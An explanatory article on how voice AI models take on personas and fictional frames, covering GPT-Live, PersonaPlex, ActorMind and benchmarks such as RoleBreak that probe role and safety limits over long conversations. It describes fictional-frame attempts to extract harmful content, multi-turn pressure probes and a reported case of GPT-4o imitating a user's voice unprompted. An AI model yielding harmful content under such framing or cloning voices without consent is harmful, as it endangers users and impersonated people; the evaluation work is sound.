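# Persona and fictional framing in voice-based AI models: behaviour and safety limits

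## How voice models work and what it means for one to play a character

A voice model is an AI system that takes speech in and gives speech out. The voice modes of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are well-known examples. People use them to look things up and practise languages. They also use them for fun, asking the model to play a character or tell a story they can take part in.

Suppose a user asks a voice model to be a pirate captain and take them on an adventure. The model answers in a growl, welcomes its new deckhand and asks which way to sail. The user has given the model a persona, which is the identity, manner, knowledge and voice that someone asks a model to keep up in a conversation. This persona is a gruff captain who knows about rigging but not smartphones. The user has also set up a fictional frame, which is an agreement, stated or implied, that what both sides say belongs to a story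 or game. Within that frame, a threat to feed the deckhand to the sharks is part of the story.

A persona does not need a fictional frame. A company's telephone agent may have a name and a cheerful manner while dealing with a caller's real lost parcel. Conversely, a bedtime story told in the assistant's ordinary voice has a fictional frame but hardly any persona.

Twenty minutes in, the deckhand asks how to mix powder for the cannons, and wants real quantities. The model might drop the captain's voice and say that it can't help with that. Or it might stay in character, say that powder is the gunner's business, and order the deckhand back to the wheel. Both replies are refusals. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, or redirects it to safe help, without giving the harmful content, whether or not the model stays in character. A reply that gives the recipe is not a refusal, even if it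 opens with a stern warning or is delivered in pirate talk.

Nobody has published a count of how many people play such games aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) gives the nearest figure. It reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, and lists bedtime stories among the things they do. That total covers both Voice and Dictation. Dictation only turns speech into a typed prompt, and the user reads the answer, so fewer people must hold spoken conversations. OpenAI does not say how many.

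### Three designs

What a voice model can detect about a speaker depends on its design. In the game, the line "I'm going over the side, captain" could come from a giggling eight-year-old or from an adult with a flat voice and slurred speech, alone late at night. The transcript would be the same for both because it omits paralinguistic cues, the information in how a person speaks, such as age, emotion or slurring. ChatGPT has had three voice designs, which differ in how much of this information reaches the model that generates the response.

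The oldest design is the cascaded system, in which a speech recognition model transcribes the user's speech, a text language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesis model reads it aloud. ChatGPT's original voice mode worked this way, and by OpenAI's account it was slow and stilted and could lose information between models. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, an engineering account from inside OpenAI, write that a cascade ignores cues such as tone and pacing. In the pirate game, the language model receives only six words, without the giggle or the slurring, and can only guess at the speaker from vocabulary or something said earlier. Information is also lost in the reply, because the language model writes the captain's lines but a different model voices them.

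Cascades have some advantages. They can use any text model in the middle, and ordinary text filters can read the whole exchange because it passes through a written form. They are also still in use. OpenAI kept the older modes available when it launched its newest design in July 2026, and many companies' voice agents still chain the three parts together. Users usually can't tell from the sound which design is answering.

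The second design, the turn-based speech-to-speech model, uses a single model that takes in audio and produces audio without a separate transcription step. ChatGPT's version was Advanced Voice Mode, which Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* dates to the summer of 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety report on the model behind it, concentrates on speech-to-speech use. Because the model works directly from sound, it can receive cues such as the giggle and the slur. Uberti and Malkani say the design preserves details that transcription loses, but they do not measure how many. Even when a cue is present in the audio, the model may not act on it.

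Timing was the weak point, because the large model could not begin until a small separate model, the turn detector, had used silence to detect that the user had finished. A short pause or noise in the room could trigger the detector too early and cut the user off, while a late trigger delayed the reply. Early triggers are a nuisance in a story game, where the player has to stop and think about where to take the story. The audio also arrived one turn at a time, so a gasp from the deckhand halfway through the captain's speech did not affect the rest of that speech.

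A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares it to a telephone and the earlier design to a walkie-talkie. OpenAI released its full-duplex models, GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, on 8 July 2026. Audio streams in and out continuously, and the model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user is still talking. The audio path no longer includes a turn detector. When a user playing a deckhand tells the model, playing the captain, of a plan to go over the side, the model can receive the tone of the line, the hesitation before it, and any sound the user makes during the captain's reply.

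The Batch's article traces the idea to two models that came before OpenAI's: Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, and PersonaPlex, an openly downloadable model that Nvidia built on Moshi and released in January 2026. OpenAI brought the idea to a mass audience. In matched conversations of five to ten minutes, its human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7 per cent of the time, and the mini version 69.2 per cent of the time. At the July launch, OpenAI compared the new models only with its own earlier one. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) compared GPT-Live-1 with other voice agents. With the text model GPT-6 Astra doing its harder reasoning, GPT-Live-1 came first on Tau3, a test of whether voice agents can complete whole tasks such as customer-service requests. The announcement also cites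 a customer, Speak, which makes a spoken language tutor and found that GPT-Live-1 cut interruptions of its learners by almost 80 per cent compared with earlier turn-based systems.

### The text model behind GPT-Live

GPT-Live combines a full-duplex voice model, which talks with the user, and a text model, which does the harder work that the voice model passes to it. OpenAI calls this delegation. When a session starts, OpenAI's server opens a second session with the text model and loads the conversation's initial context into it, so that it is ready in advance. If a question calls for a web search, deeper reasoning or several steps of work, the voice model hands it over, keeps the conversation going, and works the result into its speech when it arrives. At launch the text model was GPT-5.5. Since 10 September 2026, outside developers have been able to build on GPT-Live-1 and choose the text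 model themselves, whether a newer OpenAI model such as GPT-6 Astra or another company's.

The second model makes the pair much more capable. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 84.2 per cent against 45.3 for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the scores were 75.2 and 0.7 per cent. According to The Batch's article, the biggest gains came from the tasks that went to GPT-5.5.

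The voice model probably produces the pirate captain's banter alone, because OpenAI does not list storytelling among its reasons for delegating to the text model. The text model might come in when the deckhand asks how a real sextant works. This division matters for refusals. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the release, explains that delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model does it, while the voice model has safety training of its own. A single adventure could draw on both models, though the player would hear one captain throughout.

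Delegation can also bring back the cascade's problem of losing tone when speech is turned into text. In one of the two modes available, the developer's own application runs the second model. According to OpenAI's guide to that mode, the signal to delegate contains no task text, so the application must build the request from transcripts and its own records. The voice model may have received the slurring in the audio, but a request built from a transcript will normally leave it out. Tone would therefore probably be lost unless the developer found another way to pass it along, though OpenAI does not draw that conclusion.

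ChatGPT's conversation display, and parts of its analytics and safety systems, still require separate messages from a user and an assistant. A server therefore divides the overlapping speech of a full-duplex conversation into messages, using partial transcripts and timing to judge whose turn it is. The newest message stays provisional, and its wording and even its speaker can change as more speech comes in. A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant may never become a message. These systems thus work from a tidied written version of the conversation, though OpenAI also has safeguards that can step in while the model is speaking.

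When a user asks a voice model to play a pirate, the request becomes part of the context, the running record of the conversation from which the model produces its next words. The model itself does not change, and the character lasts as long as the model keeps following the request. Developers can assign a character in advance through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. OpenAI invites developers to set tone, pace and conversational style there.

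A conversation can also grow too long for the model's context. GPT-Live's servers then prepare a second running copy of the model with a compacted version of the conversation. The first copy keeps talking until the servers switch to the second, without an audible break. A different copy may therefore take over the role of the captain partway through a long adventure. Uberti and Malkani explain how the switch stays silent, but not how much of a role, or of the rules agreed at the start of a game, the compacted version keeps.

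OpenAI and Google have both released newer voice models since July. According to kv.by's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, GPT-Live-1.1 has replaced GPT-Live-1, and a lighter version named Quip has replaced the mini model. The report adds that OpenAI found weaker results in four areas of safety, including emotional reliance on AI. Google announced Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* reports that the model's delay before the first sound is 0.39 seconds, down from more than a second in the previous generation. Like GPT-Live, Gemini 4 Live can continue a conversation while it works on a longer task.

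Google's release also offers more voices for a character. GPT-Live launched in ChatGPT with nine preset voices and safeguards against imitating real people, whereas Google offers developers more than 2,000 voices. Companies on its top paid tier can copy a particular person's voice once Google has verified that person's spoken consent, according to Mediasat's *Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (2026). Developers can also let Gemini 4 Live watch a camera feed and speak unprompted when something in the picture changes, so a character built on it could comment on a cat walking into the kitchen. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-Live 1*, lists only audio and text as inputs for that model.

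### What changes for the person listening

Spoken replies tend to be short, partly because developers ask for short ones. OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live-1 to its coding agent includes an instruction for the agent behind the voice to answer in two short spoken sentences. A typed answer to a risky question can include context, exceptions and a telephone number, but two sentences can fit very little of that, so the system's designer has to decide what to leave out.

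A listener also cannot skim. Readers can skip a warning they have seen before or scroll back to one they missed. At an ordinary speaking pace of around 150 words a minute, a sixty-word caution lasts 24 seconds, which is a long interruption when the model is playing a pirate. The user can talk over it, which GPT-Live makes easier than before. If the caution comes at the end of a reply, an impatient user may never hear it.

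Text apps can also keep a line permanently in view, such as a note under the chat box that the character is an AI. Speech has no equivalent, since a spoken disclaimer is gone as soon as the model has said it. ChatGPT can show a transcript, information cards and, in risky conversations, written support resources, but these do little for someone who isn't looking at the screen, such as a driver or a child in bed with the lights out. According to The Batch, Bloomberg has reported that OpenAI plans to start selling a portable speaker with no screen in early 2027. Both OpenAI and Google add a watermark called SynthID to their models' speech, which software can detect but listeners can't hear.

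The user and the model also convey meaning to each other through tone. "Stay aboard a little longer" is a harmless line of dialogue on a page, but in a low, warm voice at midnight it may be closer to a plea, and the transcript would look the same. In a written story, quotation marks, italics and speakers' names show which words belong to the captain and which to the assistant. In speech, tone has to convey much of this because both speak through the same loudspeaker. Unless the model changes its voice or announces that it is stepping out of the story, the user can tell that the game has stopped only from the meaning of the words.

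## How users and developers set up a character or a story by voice

A user can set up a pirate captain with one spoken sentence, but other things also shape the character. Training largely determines what the model will refuse. If the game runs in another company's app, that company has probably written instructions for the model and chosen its voice. Any preferences the user has saved, and an eager or flat tone of voice, may also affect the replies.

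These influences can conflict, so OpenAI ranks instructions by where they come from. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, has five levels of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, such as on helping with serious violence. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them with the product or the user's age. The developer's instructions come next, then the user's. Guidelines, at the bottom, are defaults that a request can override implicitly. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. But if the developer has ruled out swearing, the pirate should not swear, because the developer ranks above the user.

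In a long story, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. The model's own earlier messages have no authority, so if it plays a captain who has sworn to tell the deckhand anything, the model is not bound by that promise. All this describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but the company acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully do so.

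### Training and the developer's instructions

Outside developers have the least control over training. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) for GPT-Live-1, so a developer who wants a storyteller has to describe one in words.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompting GPT-Live*, recommends a short description that covers the role, the speaking style and when to hand work to the text model in the background. Detailed procedures, such as how to change a booking, belong in the text model's instructions. OpenAI's template opens with the character's name and manner, followed by three policies under separate headings. The delegation policy lists the jobs for the text model. The interruption policy sets out what the voice model should do when the user talks over it, and the backchannel policy sets how often it makes listening sounds such as "mm-hmm" while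 the user is speaking.

The last two policies do much to establish a character in speech, though a typed chatbot has no use for them. OpenAI's sample coach should make eight to twelve small encouraging noises in half a minute, while its fractions tutor should listen mostly in silence. A sceptical debate partner starts objecting before the user has finished a sentence. A Hindi tutor waits through long pauses and false starts.

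The guide also includes ready-made characters for games and stories. Pip is a tiny forest sprite who squeaks, gasps and treats every small setback as a cosmic tragedy. Morrow is a horror storyteller who plays two parts, a frightened human in a quivering falsetto and a creature in a slow whisper. Both examples use the same voice design, so most of the difference between them comes from the written instructions. The character descriptions also include instructions for looking after the listener. Pip should be kind if the player struggles, and Morrow should soften or stop when asked.

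Developers don't get exact control this way. The model may carry on briefly after an interruption, and it may paraphrase a greeting that the developer wanted word for word. OpenAI advises having the application control playback where exact wording or complete silence matters. OpenAI's *Realtime prompting guide*, written for the company's earlier turn-based models, explains that raising the playback speed makes the audio faster but does not make the delivery brisk, so the developer also has to ask for a brisk manner in the prompt.

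xAI, the company behind Grok, also relies on written prompts. xAI's *Speech to Speech API* recommends addressing the model as "you", with separate headed sections for persona, guardrails and speaking style.

### The voice, and how PersonaPlex combines it with a role

The developer chooses GPT-Live-1's voice when a session starts, and changing it requires a new session. A user can ask the model to whisper or put on an accent, but no spoken request can change the underlying voice. Because the voice is a setting, the ranking of instructions does not apply to it.

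Developers can use a standard voice, copy one from a recording if OpenAI has approved them to do so, or describe one in words. A description can cover accent, apparent age, pitch, roughness, pace and how distinctive the voice should be. OpenAI suggests repeating the description in the model's instructions so that the performance matches the voice.

Nvidia's *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) handles role and voice together. It builds on Moshi, which had one fixed voice and could not be assigned a role. PersonaPlex takes a short voice recording and a written description of a role, followed by the user's live speech. The model works with three parallel streams: the user's audio, the text of its own words, and the audio of its own speech.

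Before the conversation starts, the system fills these streams with a two-part prompt. It first places the voice sample in the model's audio stream, with only padding in the text stream. It then places the role description in the model's text stream and keeps the audio stream silent. The user's stream carries a 440 Hz tone throughout both parts, and special markers separate the prompt from the dialogue. The model then generates text and speech while it listens. Because its audio stream already contains the sample, it continues in that voice, much as a text model continues in the style of its prompt.

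The two parts work equally well in either order. Roy and colleagues put the voice first so that an operator who always uses the same voice can process that part in advance and start each conversation sooner.

Moshi needed training to use such prompts. Text models wrote 105,410 customer-service conversations and 39,322 short question-and-answer exchanges, and speech synthesisers turned them into audio using voices based on more than 26,000 samples. Training on the resulting 2,250 hours of audio took six hours on eight graphics processors. The measured similarity between the voice sample and the model's speech rose from 0.10 for the original Moshi to 0.57 after training.

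The training roles covered much less than the method allows. Each was either a service agent, with a name, an employer and some facts to remember, or the same "wise and friendly teacher". For the version that Nvidia released, the team added 7,303 real conversations between people, labelled with prompts that ranged from one line about enjoying a good chat to a short biography, such as that of a teacher who has lived in California for 21 years and dislikes meetings. None of this material was designed to teach story games, so to play a pirate, PersonaPlex has to extend what it learned from service roles and small talk. The training sequences in the main experiment also lasted no more than 164 seconds, which is short for a bedtime story.

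### How ActorMind decides how to say a line

A role and a voice do not determine how a particular line should be said. "The boat has gone" could be a joke, a complaint or the saddest moment in the story. *ActorMind* (Chen, Xue and Guo, 2026) describes a system that receives the text of the next line and determines only how to deliver it.

The other inputs are a profile of the character, a description of the scene and the dialogue so far, both as text and as recordings. Four components handle them in turn:

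1. The Eye reads the profile, the scene and the earlier lines.
2. The Ear listens to the recordings and writes a description of the tone of each earlier line.
3. The Brain, a language model, takes all of this together with the next line and writes down the emotion that the line calls for. One of the paper's examples is "wistful flirtation, tinged with a hint of playful vulnerability".
4. The Mouth searches a store of the character's past recordings for the one whose emotion is closest. It passes that recording and the new line to a speech synthesiser, which imitates both the voice and the mood.

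ActorMind outputs a recording of the one line. It is a kind of cascade, but it passes the language model a written note of each speaker's tone. It runs several steps before each line, which could be awkward in live conversation.

Chen and colleagues tested ActorMind on the six main characters of the sitcom *Friends*. Listeners scored each line from 1 to 5, using the original actor's delivery as the standard. ActorMind averaged 3.56, compared with 3.05 for the best ordinary speech synthesiser. Removing the character profile lowered ActorMind's score by 0.37, and removing the Ear lowered it by 0.32. However, removing the Ear and the earlier dialogue together lowered it by only 0.22, less than removing the Ear alone. This suggests the differences are imprecise, so the test is better evidence for the general approach than for any ranking of the parts.

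### Why products restrict whose voice a character may have

ActorMind can sound like a *Friends* character because it has recordings of the actor. Chen and colleagues release only their annotations, not the audio, because the series is under copyright. A commercial product that offered the same character would have to deal with both the copyright and the actor's claim to their own voice.

Copying a voice also makes deception easy. A grandparent might ignore a strange email but trust a phone call that sounds like a grandchild. A fictional frame doesn't remove the risk, because someone can record a line spoken in a game and play it to a person who never agreed to the game.

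Models can copy a voice without being asked. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* reports that during OpenAI's testing, GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, once shouted "No!" and continued in an imitation of the user's voice. Background noise seems to have played a part. A model that works directly in sound can continue in a voice it has heard, and PersonaPlex uses this ability on purpose. OpenAI responded by restricting GPT-4o to preset voices. OpenAI later reported that GPT-Live already followed its policy on voice cloning and impersonation when testers first tried to break it.

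OpenAI doesn't let developers write a voice description that asks for an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. To copy a voice from a recording, developers must also provide a second recording in which the same speaker reads a set consent sentence, and the request fails if the wording differs at all. Google also verifies spoken consent. PersonaPlex's method has no consent step, so whoever runs the model has to add one.

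OpenAI's guide also prohibits children's voices, even invented ones. It gives no reason, though OpenAI's testers examined child-like voices as one of the risk categories before the GPT-Live release. A storyteller built on GPT-Live-1 therefore has to play a small girl as an adult reading aloud would.

### Saved settings, spoken requests and tone

Users who don't build apps can often choose a ready-made personality. In text, ChatGPT has a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI says these styles change how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. A saved memory or a request during the chat can override the chosen style.

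These presets do not currently apply to Live, the GPT-Live option in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*. Live will be the only voice mode after the two older ones retire on 11 December 2026. Someone who has picked Cynical for typed chats will therefore have to ask for sarcasm aloud. Live can draw on saved memories, and users can choose from nine main voices and some extra ones for particular languages. Changing the voice starts a new call within the same chat, so giving a second character a different voice would interrupt the story.

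Amazon designed the preset styles of Alexa+, its current assistant, for speech. Users can switch between Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy by saying "Alexa, change your personality style". Amazon builds each style from five dimensions: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. Users choose separately among eight voices, so a Sassy Alexa can sound gentle. Sassy includes sarcasm and bleeped swearing. Amazon blocks it when the Amazon Kids setting is on and otherwise requires extra security checks in the app. The style setting applies to one device, so a parent can have Sassy in the kitchen and Sweet in the bedroom.

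A spoken request is the most flexible way to set up a character, but its effect is the least likely to last. Users can ask Live to change its tone or pace, or to wait until they want a reply. OpenAI warns that Live may still respond to a long pause or someone else's voice. Anything said later can also weaken the effect of the request, whereas a developer's instructions take priority over what the user says.

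The user's tone of voice has no official rank, but it can still affect the result. In *RoleBreak*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) played PersonaPlex the same words in neutral, angry, sad and happy synthetic voices and counted how many of their criteria the replies met. The replies met 50.6 per cent of the criteria for staying in role with a neutral speaker and 56.0 per cent with an angry one. They met 34.5 per cent of the safety criteria with a neutral speaker and 39.0 per cent with a happy one. These differences are only a few points in a single model, and no emotion improved everything, but they show that two users can read out the same request and get different behaviour. PersonaPlex's own speech did not become noticeably more expressive in response.

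### A bedtime story from beginning to end

Suppose a developer builds a story app on GPT-Live-1 for parents to use with their children. Following OpenAI's template, the role description might read:

> You are Fennel, an old badger who tells bedtime stories to a child and a parent. Speak softly and slowly. Say two or three short sentences, then pause so the child can speak. Nothing in the story stays frightening for long.
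>
> Backchannel policy: an occasional quiet "mm-hm".
>
> Interruption policy: stop and listen when someone speaks.
>
> Delegation policy: tell stories without outside help.
>
> If the child is upset or asks whether you are real, drop the character and answer plainly. When the parent asks for the ending, finish within four sentences and say goodnight.

The developer can check the wording of the instructions by reading them, but can't check the performance that way. "Softly and slowly" may sound soothing in one voice and sinister in another, so OpenAI advises auditioning the voice and instructions together. Fennel's voice has to be an adult's, perhaps low and a little rough, and can't be that of a badger from a well-known film.

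At bedtime a parent says, "Fennel, tell Maya about a boat that goes looking for the moon." This spoken request supplies the plot, while the developer's text supplies the narrator, Fennel, along with the pace and the limits. A typed app would receive only the request, but the microphone also picks up "feet under the covers" and a short argument about teeth. OpenAI designed Live mainly for one speaker and warns that it may respond when people are talking to each other, so Fennel might reply to the argument.

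Two sentences into the story, Maya asks for a dragon on the boat. Her request has the same rank as her parent's and comes later, so Fennel adds the dragon. Then she asks for it to eat the crew. The developer's instruction about fright takes priority over this request, so Fennel might have the dragon open its enormous mouth and sneeze instead.

The case would be harder if the parent had begun with "no dragons tonight". Parent and child share a microphone, and both count as the user, so on a literal reading of OpenAI's ranking, Maya's later request would override the parent's. The developer could specify that the parent's instructions take priority, but the model would then have to tell the two voices apart. In a typed app, the parent could set the rule on a separate settings page.

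If Maya's voice wobbles as she asks for the dragon, the model can receive the wobble too, but without testing, the developer cannot assume that the model will make the dragon gentler in response.

The dragon is halfway through explaining its cold when Maya shouts, "Wait, what's his name?" The interruption policy now applies, though Fennel may keep talking for a moment before stopping. The model has to treat this as a question but ignore a cough, or a sleepy "uh-huh" that means carry on. After naming the dragon, Fennel has to go back a little before continuing the story, because Maya missed the end of the interrupted sentence and can't look back at it.

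When the parent whispers "finish up now", the model follows the developer's rule for endings, and the boat finds the moon in four sentences. If nobody whispers anything, the model receives only silence, which could mean that Maya is asleep or that she is thinking about the dragon. The app could ask whether she is still awake, but the question might wake her. A typed chat can wait all night at no cost, but an open GPT-Live-1 session costs the developer five cents a minute, so the app needs a rule for when to hang up.

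## How long a spoken character holds

A pirate captain played by a voice model can break character in his words or in his tone of voice. He might forget the name of his ship, explain how to reset a smartphone, or reveal the hiding place he swore to keep secret. He might also announce a mutiny in the cheerful tone of a hotel receptionist.

To hold a character, a voice model has to keep the same identity, knowledge, values and limits in what it says from one turn to the next. It also has to keep the same timbre, the quality that distinguishes one voice from another, and consistent prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech). Emotion is harder to define as a target because it should change with the story. A captain who is furious about a mutiny shouldn't still sound furious in a later, lighthearted scene.

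Timbre is probably the easiest part of a spoken character to keep consistent in a product like GPT-Live-1, where the voice is a setting that lasts for the whole session. The other parts depend on what the model generates at each turn.

### How researchers score the words and the sound

Listening to thousands of conversations takes people a long time, so researchers usually have another AI model do the scoring. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechRole*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can take in audio directly. Their benchmark covers 98 characters from films, television, animation and games, and has eight measures:

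- **Role:** whether the replies reflect the character's personality, and whether they stay within what the character knows.
- **Sound:** fluency, naturalness, whether the prosody suits the character throughout, and whether the emotion suits the scene.
- **Interaction:** whether the model follows the instruction without stepping out of role, and whether the conversation stays coherent.

The judge compares each reply with a reference reply and marks both out of ten. To get the score, Jiang and colleagues divide the reply's mark by the reference's and average the result over three synthetic recordings of the reference. A score of 1 means the judge rated the reply as highly as the reference.

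In English, GPT-4o Audio scored 1.098 for fluency and 1.021 for naturalness, but only 0.816 for emotion and 0.774 for personality. A cascaded system with a small open text model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.964 for emotion and 0.951 for personality. A voice can evidently sound fluent and natural while portraying its character weakly. The cascade may have had an advantage, though, because it used one of the three speech synthesisers that produced the references.

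Jiang and colleagues also asked three experts to rate half of the test replies. In English, the judge and the experts agreed on which of two systems was better in 75 per cent of pairs for personality and 96 per cent for prosody. In Chinese, they agreed in 95 per cent of pairs for personality and 71 per cent for prosody. The English comparison covered only eight systems, or 28 pairs, so a few close calls can shift the English figures a lot. The figures also measure agreement about whole systems, and a judge can rank systems well while often being wrong about individual replies.

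In *Speech-DRAME*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of more than 23,000 individual spoken replies in English and Mandarin, using two sets of questions. The "archetype" questions are broad, such as whether a line sounds like a firefighter comforting a trapped child. The "realism" questions start from a detailed character and scene. They cover pitch, rhythm and stress, the accuracy, strength and development of the emotion, and whether the voice fits the character and the performance fits the story. Some lines came with a deliberately wrong description. One paired an opera performer's account of a battle with the profile of an introverted software engineer.

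Shi and colleagues then measured the correlation between automatic and human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in SpeechRole, reached 0.236 on the archetype questions and 0.353 on the realism questions when given no examples. DRAME-Eval, a judge that Shi and colleagues trained on human ratings, reached 0.629 and 0.602. The 0.629 is inflated because it combines two languages with different average scores. Within each language, the correlation averaged about 0.39.

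Most of that test speech was synthetic. On 1,084 recordings of human actors, all in Mandarin, DRAME-Eval's scores had a weak negative correlation with listeners' ratings (−0.142). Differences between the four actors explain part of this, but the correlation was only 0.029 even among recordings of the same actor. A single human rater reached 0.34 on the same comparison. The trained judge may have learned to recognise the faults of speech synthesisers more than good acting. If so, it would still be of some use for testing voice models, whose speech is also synthetic, but less so as their speech improves.

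### RoleBreak's nine systems

SpeechRole's test conversations average fewer than two turns, and Speech-DRAME scores one line at a time, so neither benchmark tests whether a model can stay in character for long. Wang and colleagues built RoleBreak to test longer conversations. It has 310 roles and 6,688 turns, an average of 21.57 per conversation. Some of the roles are characters, and others consist of a relationship with the user, responsibilities and limits.

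Five annotators planned the conversations so that later turns could depend on facts, promises or events from earlier ones. They also added moments that put pressure on the character's identity, knowledge, emotions, safety limits or secrets. In a pirate version, the deckhand might name the parrot in turn 3, ask for its name in turn 15, and insist in turn 18 that the captain admit to being a computer program. A language model drafted the user's lines, people revised them, and a speech synthesiser read them in voices copied from real speakers.

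The turns come with 11,743 specific criteria, each concerning the interaction, the persona or safety. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether the replies met them. Three people independently checked a random sample of 312 of these decisions, and the model agreed with the human judgement on 295 of them (94.55 per cent).

This agreement is much higher than in Speech-DRAME, probably because the question is much narrower. Whether the captain remembered the parrot's name has a yes-or-no answer, unlike whether he sounded haunted enough. However, the percentage is not corrected for chance agreement, and the check did not cover the emotion in the voice, which a separate program scored.

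The table's persona, safety, interaction and vocal emotion columns show the percentage of criteria or emotion targets that each system met. The two failure columns show the average first-failure turn, the turn when a system first broke a rule of its role or a safety rule.

| System | Design | Persona | First persona failure | Safety | First safety failure | Interaction | Vocal emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
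| Qwen3.5-27B | Cascaded | 80.3 | 10.4 | 71.7 | 11.6 | 62.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Cascaded | 73.2 | 9.1 | 62.8 | 10.4 | 52.6 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Cascaded | 68.4 | 7.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 | 48.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Cascaded | 58.6 | 6.0 | 42.2 | 7.7 | 36.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Speech-to-speech | 69.5 | 8.8 | 54.7 | 9.4 | 56.9 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Speech-to-speech | 64.6 | 7.0 | 51.0 | 8.9 | 52.9 | 14.0 |
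| Covo-Audio-Chat | Speech-to-speech | 62.4 | 7.0 | 51.4 | 9.1 | 48.7 | 14.0 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Speech-to-speech | 56.5 | 6.6 | 42.8 | 8.0 | 41.2 | 14.7 |
| PersonaPlex | Full-duplex | 50.6 | 5.6 | 34.5 | 6.7 | 31.9 | 10.0 |

The best system met 80.3 per cent of the persona criteria, yet its first persona failure came on average at turn 10.4, less than halfway through a typical conversation. It also missed more than a quarter of the safety criteria, and PersonaPlex missed almost two-thirds. Across the nine systems, those that kept to their roles best were generally also the safest, so there is no sign that staying in character made a system less safe.

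PersonaPlex came last in every column, but it is the only full-duplex system in the comparison and was trained mostly on service roles and small talk, so its result is weak evidence about full-duplex models in general. The nine systems also include none of OpenAI's or Google's voice products, so RoleBreak's results don't show how long ChatGPT would stay in character as the captain.

None of the nine systems reached 15 per cent on vocal emotion. Wang and colleagues scored this only on the 1,856 turns that called for an emotion other than neutral or calm. The program emotion2vec+ classified the emotion in each reply, and the reply passed if the result matched any emotion the annotators had accepted. The annotators chose from eight emotions, so a random pick would match a single target 12.5 per cent of the time, and the systems did about as well as chance by this measure.

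The measure itself is shaky. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) compared a related program, Emotion2vec-Large, with human listeners and found agreement on emotion of 0.476, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. RoleBreak also has no score for a human actor reading the same lines, so nobody knows how close to 100 a good performance would come. The low scores are still reasonable evidence that the systems act poorly with their voices, but scores between 12.9 and 14.7 are too close together to rank the systems.

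### Model size and the user's tone

The four cascaded systems use the same speech recogniser and synthesiser and differ only in the size of the text model between them, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. Increasing that model from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the persona score from 58.6 to 80.3 and the safety score from 42.2 to 71.7. The first persona failure moved from turn 6.0 to turn 10.4, and the first safety failure from turn 7.7 to turn 11.6.

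Vocal emotion rose only from 13.0 to 14.1. A better text model can write the captain a more heartbroken line, but the same synthesiser still has to speak it. A developer can therefore make the captain more consistent by using a larger text model, but will need another way to make the voice more expressive.

When Wang and colleagues varied the emotion in the user's voice, the timing of PersonaPlex's first failures hardly changed. The first persona failure ranged from turn 5.4 with a sad user to turn 6.0 with an angry one. The first safety failure ranged from turn 6.7 with a neutral user to turn 7.2 with a sad one.

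PersonaPlex met more persona criteria with a happy user than with a neutral one (54.6 against 50.6 per cent), but its first failure came a tenth of a turn earlier. Both results are possible because the percentage counts every failure, while the first-failure turn depends only on when the first one occurs. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, and a tenth of a turn is probably noise, so the test gives little reason to think that a user's tone affects how soon mistakes start.

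### What a first failure at turn 10.4 means

It would be easy to read 10.4 as a promise of ten good turns followed by a collapse. A simple model gives a better picture. Suppose that a character has the same chance, *p*, of failing at every turn, and that the conversation lasts *N* turns. It always reaches the first turn. It reaches the second without a failure with probability 1 − *p*, the third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the average first-failure turn:

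1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*) / *p*

The sum stops at *N* because RoleBreak records the length of the conversation when no failure occurs. Setting *N* to 21.57 and the average to 10.4 gives a *p* of about 0.08:

(1 − 0.92^21.57) / 0.08 ≈ (1 − 0.166) / 0.08 ≈ 10.4

The best system has roughly an 8 per cent chance of breaking its role on each turn. At that rate, about 66 per cent of conversations would get through five turns without a failure, 43 per cent would get through ten, and one in six would reach the end. Dividing 1 by 10.4 would give 9.6 per cent, which is too high because it ignores the conversations that ended before the role broke.

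By the same calculation, PersonaPlex has a nearly 18 per cent chance of a persona failure on each turn, and fewer than 2 per cent of its conversations would finish without one. The best system has a chance of just under 7 per cent of a safety failure on each turn, and a little over a fifth of its conversations would finish without one.

All of this rests on simplifying assumptions:

- **The chance of failure stays the same.** RoleBreak's pressure comes at particular moments, and some probes need a history to refer back to. The real chance must rise and fall.
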